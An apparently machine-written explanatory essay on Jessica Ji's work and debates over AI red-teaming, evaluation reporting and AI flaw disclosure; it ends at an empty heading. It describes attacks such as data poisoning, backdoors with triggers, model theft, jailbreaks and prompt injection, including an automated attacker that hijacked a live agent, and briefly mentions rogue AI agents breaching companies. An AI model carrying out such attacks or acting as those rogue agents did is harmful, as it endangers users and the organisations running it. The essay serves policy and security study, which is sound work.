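# Jessica Ji on AI red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and AI cybersecurity policy

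## Jessica Ji's work and the dispute over what "AI red-teaming" means

Jessica Ji is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank in Washington, DC, that writes mainly for US policymakers. She was a software engineer at Expedia Group before joining CSET's CyberAI Project, which studies the intersection of AI and cybersecurity. CSET also advises federal agencies directly. According to her CSET profile, she and Ali Crawford sent comments on the cyber workforce to the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2022, and in 2024 she was on one of two CSET teams that answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. She co-wrote most of her longer work, including *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024) with Jenny Jun, Maggie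 Wu and Rebecca Gelles. In 2025, she worked with Kyle Crichton, Abhiram Reddy, Ali Crawford, Mia Hoffmann, Colin Shea-Blymyer and John Bansemer to condense more than 7,000 recommended AI practices from 52 reports into one framework. She has also written op-eds on state and federal AI rules with Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan. Her latest project, again with Shea-Blymyer, is *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, an interview study of 17 people who test AI systems for a living. She has written about AI testing more steadily than any other subject since 2023, starting with what the term "red-teaming" means.

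### From war games to chatbots

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term "red-teaming" to exercises in which some of the US military's own people played the enemy and probed for weak points. The enemy team was red because it represented the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the home side was blue. Security professionals later adopted both the method and the colours. In cyber red-teaming, testers imitate a real attacker, with the owner's permission, and try to get into a network, building or computer system while a blue team tries to keep them out.

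AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity, and its meaning became looser in the process. Nearly everyone would agree that AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, but people disagree about which failures count and which ways of causing them count.

A competition in August 2023 did a lot to fix one meaning of "AI red-teaming" in the public mind. The White House co-hosted it at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 volunteers tried to get eight large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to produce outputs they shouldn't. Challenges included getting a model to give a confident wrong answer to a maths problem and extracting a fake credit card number. The organisers had lowered the technical barriers, so novices and some children took part. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*,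 Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) saw the event as a sign of strong enthusiasm for red-teaming as a remedy for the harms of generative AI.

The volunteers worked only by typing prompts, looking for ones that would get past a model's guardrails, the restrictions a developer puts on what the model will output or do. A prompt that succeeds is commonly called a jailbreak. The general activity is prompt-based adversarial testing, which means trying to draw unwanted outputs from a language model through inputs that any user can type.

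### Ji's objection

Two months after the competition, Ji published a CSET post titled *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* She argues that cyber red-teamers try to break in or simulate damage as an actual attacker would, while someone who types clever prompts into a finished chatbot may never hack anything. She repeats other experts' point that prompt hacking is more like the stress tests engineers run on software than a simulated attack. Prompt hacking caught on, she writes, because it requires no access to a model's inner workings and its results attract attention. OpenAI and other companies had encouraged people to associate it with red-teaming by announcing that expert "red teams" had tested models such as GPT-4.

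She then explains that the narrow usage leaves out attacks on the model itself and on the software around it. It also leaves out every AI system that is not a language model, many of which take no typed instructions but still need to work under strain. And it favours safety over security. In Ji's usage, AI safety means reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a chatbot producing hate speech. AI security means defending the system against malicious actors, such as a rival copying a company's model, which nobody will discover by chatting with the model.

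The attacks she wants testers to cover are these:

- In model theft, an intruder copies the model and can then run it without the developer's controls.
- In data exfiltration, an attacker extracts data that the model can reach, for example through a plug-in that links a chatbot to another service.
- With adversarial inputs, an attacker alters what goes into a model, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.
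- In data poisoning, an attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.
- With a backdoor, an attacker manipulates a model so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger word or input appears.

This list is the strongest part of her case because it is easy to check against the DEF CON format. Volunteers typing prompts into a chat window could not have learned whether a thief could copy one of the eight models from its developer's servers, and they could have found a backdoor only by happening to type its trigger.

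Her evidence about usage is more mixed. She cites accounts of red-teaming that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had recently published, all of which went beyond prompts. Google's included exfiltration and backdoor attacks, while NVIDIA's covered the whole development process and added tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined crisis. So some of the largest firms already used the word in roughly the sense she wanted. Ji argues that other companies lack the money and security staff to do the same but will still say they have "red-teamed" a model. A buyer or regulator who hears the word therefore cannot tell which tests took place, and should not conclude that the model is both safe and secure.

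In the post, Ji complains that people use "red-teaming" both too narrowly, for prompting alone, and too widely, for AI testing of every kind. She seems to worry that a company could do only the prompting and claim credit for the full range of testing. She writes that red-teaming is "a single phase" in a longer process of finding weaknesses. She proposes a shared definition, preferably one that covers security as well as safety, but leaves open whether "red-teaming" is the right word for AI at all. She considers the competition a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing, and hopes that future versions will let the hackers use their hacking skills.

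A year later she returned to DEF CON with Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET research fellow, to see whether people had come to agree on the term's meaning. In their post for CSET (2024), Ji and Shea-Blymyer report that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for prompt-based adversarial testing, the meaning she had argued against. Attendees with a cybersecurity background still associated the phrase with "network hacking", while people in the conference's AI Village mostly did not. Ji and Shea-Blymyer concluded that prompt testing and cyber red-teaming need different test environments and expertise, and that neither can replace the other because they assess different things.

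That finding is an informed impression from talks and conversations at one conference, not a survey. Research on the published literature points the same way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described testers exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target or using conventional software exploits. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but such a clear split is unlikely to be due to chance.

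Ji's position also shifted in the 2024 post, although she does not present it as a change. In 2023 she wanted to broaden the term to cover security. By 2024 her practical advice was closer to naming the two tests separately and doing both. This position is more defensible because it does not depend on winning an argument about vocabulary that the security side was already losing.

### Other ways to draw the line

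Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, draw the opposite conclusion from the same split. They think the two communities should merge, with AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Their best argument is that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. A chatbot or a self-driving car combines a model with many layers of conventional code, and parts that are secure on their own can be insecure together. A team that tests only the model, or only the code, is therefore not acting as a real attacker would. They also point out that cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, shared tools and a habit of writing down a threat model, a statement of which system is under test, who might cause harm, through what weakness and with what result. The field has already adapted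 to the internet and cloud computing, and they see no reason to rebuild all of this for AI.

Sinha and colleagues also report two objections to their view, that AI may differ in kind from software and that the habits of cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a young field. They reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do. This is persuasive for theft and exfiltration, but less so for a chatbot that worsens a user's mental health, where nobody has broken in. They partly concede this when they advise cyber red teams to bring in psychologists and sociologists for such cases. Their position is close to Ji and Shea-Blymyer's in substance, since one team can run two distinct tests.

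Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, give psychologists and sociologists a much more central role. They treat red-teaming as a social practice as well as a technical one, and ask who decides what counts as harm, who does the testing and how the work affects them. Their argument is strong because harmful outputs often lack the fairly clear test of success that a break-in has. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) point out in *Red Teaming AI* that everyone would call it a failure if a chatbot revealed a person's social security number, but people disagree about how toxic a given sentence is. They also note that a system can look free of discrimination simply because nobody told the red team to look for it.

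The choice of testers partly determines what red-teaming finds. Gillespie and colleagues write that before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the industry's term for policing content on platforms. Their essay compares this with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own employees to judge harmful posts and underestimated what women and minorities faced. The essay draws on earlier research, and the parallel is more suggestive than proven. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, raises similar questions with stronger evidence, from 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. It asks whose interests the exercise protects, and whether the public is to be protected or used as a resource. Ji's pairing of safety and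 security allows for these questions but doesn't answer them.

Some red-teamers and researchers go further and hold that red-teaming need not involve adversarial methods, because the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays the attacker. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a post based on a workshop, reports this view in a footnote and says that most participants thought red-teaming does involve adversarial methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a definition that would allow non-adversarial tests: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

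The best reason to accept the wider sense is that AI systems can now do damage without an attacker. In CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, Shea-Blymyer describes an office assistant that an outsider could trick into emailing confidential information, but that could also destroy digital infrastructure on its own while working for a well-meaning user. A tool built to find the first danger may miss the second. The second danger is now plausible, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue AI agents breached several companies in the summer of 2026. The drawback of the wider sense is that, without an adversary, little separates red-teaming from careful testing in general, which is the confusion Ji warned about in 2023.

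### What a law would require

The definition matters because governments write the term into rules. Suppose a law requires the maker of a chatbot to "red-team" it before release. Under the narrow meaning, the company could pay people to type prompts for a week and file the results. If Sinha and colleagues are right about the term, the company must also let testers attack its servers, its plug-ins and the stored model. Gillespie and colleagues would also want it to explain how it chose the testers and which harms to test for. If red-teaming doesn't require an adversary, almost any organised test might qualify.

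*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed in the same month as Ji's post, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It said red teams "most often" use adversarial methods, and its examples of flaws were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviours, limitations and risks of misuse. It did not list theft, poisoning or backdoors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out at the time that the definition was not limited to security and did not strictly require an attack, so it could cover many kinds of test.

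The duty attached to this definition was weaker than it sounds. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write within 270 days. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red-teaming they "had conducted" on a few dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. On the plain wording, a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. A separate clause required companies to describe how they protected their models from theft, but it did not mention having a red team try to steal one.

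It made some sense for the order to define red-teaming loosely and leave the details to a standards agency, because methods were unsettled in 2023 and a detailed list might have become outdated. But Fazelpour and colleagues argued that a loose definition lets companies certify their own products and control how others hold them to account. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, before either view had been tested. He also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under it (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

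Federal policy has since returned to voluntary testing. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on AI companies to cooperate and explicitly does not require a licence or clearance before release, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws for frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

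The definition is still unsettled in Congress. A July 2026 bill text in the U.S. Senate (2026) offers a tighter one that lists specific attacks, including data poisoning, evasion, attacks on privacy, model theft, and attempts to get around a system's safety mechanisms. That covers most of Ji's list and would make it much harder for a developer to pass off a week of prompting as compliance. But the definition concerns weaknesses that "a third party" could exploit, so it seems to exclude an assistant that wrecks a network while helping an honest user.

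## What red-teaming can show and how its results should be reported

Red-teaming can prove that an AI system has a weakness but not that it has none. This is the central claim of *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (CSET, 2025), which grew out of a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry. The post appears on Ji's CSET profile, and its argument is close to her 2023 warning about companies that overstate what their tests show. CSET describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. People often treat it as a guarantee, so they take a promise to red-team a model for safety to mean that the model is safe.

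Red-teaming can miss a flaw that would affect many users. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request once in every 1,000 tries. If testers make 500 independent tries, the chance that they see no failure is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. They would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. If a million users each made one such request, about 1,000 would get a harmful answer.

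Real testing can do better or worse than this. Skilled testers choose their attempts deliberately, so they may find a rare failure much sooner. But their attempts aren't independent, and 500 variations on one idea test for fewer kinds of failure than 500 different ideas. For example, testing only in English won't reveal a failure that occurs only in Welsh, however many attempts testers make.

### Four problems and their remedies

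CSET groups the difficulties under measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. Measurement is difficult partly because there is no agreed way to measure qualities like safety and capability. A company planning an exercise has to guess how its model will affect the world, and that guess determines who joins the red team, which scenarios they try and what the company does about the results. CSET first recommends being clear about what the exercise should measure. If the aim is to test a model's guardrails, for instance, testers could attack one version with the guardrails and one without.

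If the guarded version gives a forbidden answer to 2 prompts out of 100 and the unguarded version does so for 90, the guardrails are preventing most of the forbidden answers. If the unguarded version does so for only 3, the model probably couldn't or wouldn't have answered most of the prompts anyway, so the low score is weak evidence that the guardrails work. Outside testers need the developer's help to make this comparison because the public normally gets only the guarded version. If the developer trained the restraint into the model instead of adding a filter on top, a clean unguarded version may not exist.

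CSET also suggests using edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ, usually calculated as the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or words needed to turn one into the other. For example, "Tell me a story" becomes "Tell me a short story" by adding one word, or six characters including the space. A tester who has a prompt that defeats one version of a model could count the changes the prompt needs to defeat the next version. If changing two letters is enough, the developer probably blocked little more than the exact wording of the original prompt.

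Edit distance ignores meaning. "The shop is now open" and "The shop is not open" differ by one letter, while two requests for the same thing may share hardly any words. A large distance could mean that the guardrails have improved, or just that the tester started again with different phrasing.

Most exercises test one model on its own, which leaves out the combined weaknesses that worry Sinha and colleagues. CSET recommends testing whole systems where possible, such as an app that passes data between an LLM and a search engine. It also recommends repeating the tests, because a result can go out of date when the model, its guardrails or the red team changes. Releasing a model to a small group first, as software firms do with beta tests, would show how ordinary users behave. Another option is to list the few things a model may do, instead of everything it may not, and have the red team probe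 that boundary. This would suit a tool that books appointments much better than a general chatbot, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

CSET accepts that companies have trade secrets and that describing how they look for weaknesses could help attackers. But workshop participants from every background wanted more transparency. CSET wants outsiders to have enough information to judge an exercise, and suggests that NIST collect and publish good testing practices.

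CSET's ideas on incentives are the least developed. Making companies liable for the harm their models cause would give them a reason to test more thoroughly, but CSET concedes that such harm is hard to quantify and that liability might not make anyone more open. It thinks narrower rules, such as those on harm to children or intimate images made without consent, may be more politically feasible. These would encourage companies to test for those specific harms, but would leave the rest of a model's behaviour to the developer's judgement.

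### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

The organisers of DEF CON's second Generative Red Team event had already tried a stricter test in August 2024. CSET reported that, unlike in 2023, everyone examined a single model and the event focused on how to report its flaws. Participants sent their prompts through Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The organisers counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, a document that sets out how a model and its guardrails should behave. An LLM can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. A team of judges worked through the weekend to evaluate every report by hand. Shea-Blymyer won the competition.

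The judges could check each claim against the model card. But if a developer promises little in the card, it is hard to show that the developer broke a promise, and a harm that nobody thought to mention may not count as a flaw.

In their CSET post after the event, Ji and Shea-Blymyer welcomed software such as Inspect and Microsoft's PyRIT because it automates the tedious work of sending the same prompt many times, which a statistical standard of proof requires. But people still have to decide which flaws are worth looking for, and the software handles only certain kinds of input. They expected organisations to still need human experts to judge many results, because what counts as a harm is often subjective. They left open how much of the work machines could eventually do and what assurance automated tests could provide.

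Evelyn Yee, who wrote *AI Red-Teaming Design* for CSET, examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the model's answers. Yee saw no tool with explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. She acknowledges that AI scorers are much faster than people and better at grasping meaning than older methods that match strings of text. But she is concerned that they also make things up and judge with bias, and that one AI may miss another's mistake.

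The choice of evaluator can change which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers, which two older Meta models had given under one method of attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. A classifier called HarmBench reversed the order, with 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, although that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A human annotator found almost no difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

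Some of this was plain error, as when the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. In other cases the evaluators seemed to disagree about what counts as harm, such as an absurd fake news story. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but these were mostly the easy cases. Of the 48 answers that the human labelled as successful attacks, 39 were among the 112 they disagreed on. The human labels came from one member of the research team, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth, so the exact rates matter less than the reversal.

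### What a report should contain

If instructions, judges and definitions of failure can all change the result, readers need to know about them. In their latest study, Ji and Shea-Blymyer asked 17 AI red-teaming practitioners how they test, how this affects what they report, and what stands in the way of a standard format. They looked for recurring themes in the interviews and presented the results at DEF CON in 2026. They found that two things do most to shape an exercise: the organisation in which it takes place and its threat model. The practitioners agreed that a report should cover four things, which an imaginary test of an airline's booking assistant can illustrate:

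- The threat model. A dishonest customer tries to get the assistant to reveal another passenger's travel plans.
- Details of the method. Three testers made 200 attempts on a named version of the assistant, and a person checked every answer.
- The harms that testing produced. The assistant revealed a passenger's flight in 6 of the 200 attempts.
- Information that helps someone fix the problem. The leaks stopped when the assistant had to ask for a booking reference first.

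A developer could act on such a report, and a regulator could see what it doesn't cover, such as an outsider breaking into the airline's database. Readers would learn very little about the same test from a headline that the assistant "resisted 97% of attacks".

There is a good case for adding a fifth item to reports on tests of dangerous knowledge, a baseline for what a motivated person could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. Red-team reports rarely include one, and without it a reader can't tell how much danger the model has added. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because nobody then learns whether a user could do anything with it.

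Interviews with 17 people are a good way to learn what kinds of problems testers run into and why, but they can't show how common those problems are across the industry, and a different 17 might have put other items on the list. Because the interviewees were people who do the testing, their agreement is good evidence of what testers consider essential but weaker evidence of what a buyer or regulator needs. The study also did not test whether better reports lead to safer systems. Still, the complaint about reporting also appears outside this group. *Organization Matters* (2025), a separate study of red-teamers at work, cites earlier research which found that missing guidelines and reporting standards undermine their work.

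### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn that much public talk about red-teaming verges on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. They studied the research literature and six exercises, most run by companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exercises often had goals as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped broad goals would lead testers to explore widely, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Specific examples of bad behaviour became public in only three of the six cases. In one of these, the developer released all 38,961 attacks.

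Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object when people present it as an answer to every possible risk. They think presenting it this way does more to calm regulators than to solve anything. They had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so their evidence supports criticism of public claims much better than a judgment of the testing itself.

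Ji largely shares this complaint. In March 2025, she and Shea-Blymyer hosted a discussion with testers from Microsoft, MITRE and Apollo Research, which CSET introduced by calling red-teaming "far from a silver bullet". She seems more hopeful that better measurement and reporting can repair the practice, though the critics propose a similar remedy. The 2024 critique ends with a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, and a company that answered them all publicly would be hard to accuse of theatre. The questions cover most of what the 17 practitioners wanted in a report, but they are more demanding. They include whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker, what instructions the testers received, and who is responsible for fixing what they find.

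### Automated attackers

Others think machines can now do much of the attacking. Their best evidence is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models and announced in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), human red-teaming is too slow to keep pace with new models and can't produce enough varied attacks to train them on. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. It learned by self-play, earning rewards for successful attacks while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. Progress on one side forced the other to improve. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

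OpenAI recreated an earlier red-teaming challenge, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. It also hijacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An early version found a new class of attack, which counts against Yee's remark that generative AI struggles with the creativity that red-teaming needs.

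It is harder to say how safe GPT-5.6 has become. OpenAI reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports a failure rate of just under 23% against GPT-Red's strongest attacks. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of attacks, but someone who saw only the first would think the model much safer. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so the model's resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers that use other methods. Better evidence is that, on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

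The Next Web reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers still catch things it misses. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teamers alongside it.

Ji commented on GPT-Red in MIT Technology Review on the day of the announcement, according to CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). She thought self-play was a good approach and the results looked very promising. She also expected human expertise to remain "very important", and said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Her view had changed a little since 2024. The software she and Shea-Blymyer were discussing then mostly repeated prompts people had written, whereas GPT-Red devises its own.

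Whether she is right about human expertise depends on how much of it large-scale automated testing can replace. Scale clearly helps find rare failures. If an automated attacker made 10,000 attempts, it would almost certainly trigger the hypothetical flaw that appears once in 1,000. But someone still has to decide what to look for. For example, each of GPT-Red's training scenarios came with a threat model that specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success.

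Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the framing of instructions matters when an AI does the attacking. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite them to target three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team ran them against five models. Another AI judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable.

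Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Defining the harm was associated with a lower success rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7% without a definition. More detail about the intended harm could also make attacks less successful. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific harm, apparently because the specific requests triggered refusals. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by 1.31. The main patterns held when the team used a frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

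These effects are modest. The length of the instructions, their level of detail, and the presence of examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than the others because they are based on only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The study also relied on a single AI judge, which carries the risks that Wan and colleagues identified.

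A machine could run all 45 versions with little compute, which would reduce the dependence on any one person's phrasing. It would not help with a harm that none of the versions mentioned, or one that the judge didn't recognise. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of a given kind is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. They want testers to publish their instructions with the results, or at least describe them where the full text could help an attacker.

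## How flaws in AI systems should be disclosed

Outside researchers and ordinary users who discover a flaw in an AI system often don't know where to report it, unlike testers on the company's own red team. Cybersecurity has a well-established way of handling such reports for ordinary software, but people disagree about how much of it will work for AI.

Ji has published much less on disclosure than on red-teaming. CSET's 2025 post on red-teaming has one sentence on it, which suggests that AI testing may have more to learn from cybersecurity, where public disclosure is essential. Her study with Shea-Blymyer of 17 practitioners is about what testers should write down, not whom they should tell. She addressed disclosure most clearly in a few comments to WIRED in July 2026 about a new reporting site called FLARE-AI. Others, some at CSET, have developed the main positions.

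### How it works for ordinary software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it before making it public. It usually goes like this:

1. Discovery. A researcher finds that a photo app lets strangers open private albums.
2. Private report. She sends the details to the company. If several companies' products share the weakness, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
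3. Fix. The company writes a patch while she keeps quiet for an agreed period, often a few months.
4. Public notice. The company or the coordinator describes the weakness and tells users to install the patch.
5. Catalogue entry. The weakness receives an identifier in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that security teams everywhere can check whether they run the affected version.

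The time limit protects users from early publication and stops the company from ignoring the report forever. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches. But the process works best when a patch can remove the weakness, everyone runs the same few versions, and people agree on what counts as a weakness.

### Four differences

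In *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that machine learning often fails to meet these conditions. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, so their examples are mostly systems that recognise images, faces or voices.

A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, but a model learns its behaviour from data and rarely has a single faulty line to correct. For example, faint patterns of noise can fool an image classifier. The winning model in a competition to solve this problem needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided not to fix it because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

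As a result, many systems will remain in use with weaknesses their makers know about. Even an affordable fix may not be worthwhile, because correcting one weakness can create another. For example, a defence against images altered to hide a tank might make it easier to fake the presence of one. Lohn and Hoffman compare such systems to old copies of Windows XP, which left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017.

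A weakness may also exist in only one person's copy of a model. If a phone adapts to its owner's face, a deceptive image might unlock only that phone. Security teams usually look for vulnerable machines by checking their software versions, but this helps little when each machine's model has learned something different.

Lohn and Hoffman judged that published attacks on machine learning were of little practical use to criminals. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might fool a recognition system in most frames of a video and still fail because of one frame shot from a bad angle. Researchers also tended to assume that attackers already had the access they needed.

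If a vendor can't remove a weakness, telling only the vendor achieves little. Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected responsibility to shift towards users and their security teams, who can still decide how much to rely on the system. A phone's owner can turn off face recognition, for instance, or keep sensitive data elsewhere. They recommended that disclosures inform users as well as vendors, and that organisations get better at assessing the risks of the systems they use. They also wanted more research on mitigations, which make a weakness harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. A second, independent sensor is one example.

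Their most surprising recommendation was that people who report flaws should supply working attacks more often. A security team may have no other way to find out whether its own version of a model is vulnerable, and they thought the risk of sharing them was low because the attacks were so unreliable.

### What has changed since 2022

Lohn and Hoffman's judgement about unreliable attacks is now their most outdated. Anyone can try a jailbreak by copying the prompt, and it doesn't depend on lighting or camera angles. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Working examples still help the people who have to fix a model, but anyone reporting a flaw now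 has a much stronger reason to send them privately. Lohn and Hoffman's view may still hold for the physical attacks they mostly had in mind.

Shifting responsibility to users also makes less sense for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can change a filter for everyone at once, while users can't inspect the model and have few settings to adjust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Both may be right, since blocking one known method is much easier than preventing every future one. Lohn and Hoffman's argument applies better to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't recall those copies, so whoever runs them has to protect them.

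According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a flaw in one model can spread unnoticed to dozens of products built on the same technology. Someone who finds such a flaw may now have too many companies to notify.

### Extending the existing system

In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford programme on technology and geopolitics held a workshop on whether ordinary security processes could handle AI vulnerabilities. Ji did not co-write the resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023). It recommends that AI developers and security staff experiment with extending their existing processes to cover these vulnerabilities.

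The best argument for using the existing disclosure system is that security people already define a vulnerability broadly enough to include flaws in AI. Musser and colleagues use the definition from *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), which covers any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", whatever the technical cause. If a shop's chatbot reveals a customer's address, the harm to the customer is the same whether the cause was a clever prompt or a coding error. The existing system also has experienced coordinators and a public catalogue, which would take years to build again.

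Musser and colleagues accept most of the differences that Lohn and Hoffman described, and add that it is often unclear what counts as an AI vulnerability. Sunglasses can defeat face recognition, for example, but most people who wear them aren't trying to do that. Most of the attacks known at the time came from laboratories, and participants generally avoided proposing sweeping legal changes. Musser and colleagues see no need to amend anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI.

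The best evidence on whether existing channels can carry AI flaws comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, who examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Model developers did better than average, with only 8% lacking a channel. Where companies did mention AI, their willingness to accept a report depended heavily on the kind of flaw. These are the numbers of times that policies declared some common types in or out of scope:

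| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 1 | 6 |

Existing channels therefore seem able to handle AI flaws that resemble ordinary security problems, provided the company has a channel at all. They are much less reliable for flaws in what a model says. The reasons companies gave most often for excluding these were that the flaw had too little demonstrable impact or was expected behaviour. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair reason to exclude a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, but a poor one if the chatbot explains how to build a weapon, because other people could be harmed.

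Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public records of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of incidents involving the companies in their sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists are more likely to write about misinformation than about a security flaw that was quietly fixed. Companies may also accept reports that their policies don't cover. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. But someone deciding whether to report a flaw can rely only on the written policy.

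### One report for everyone affected

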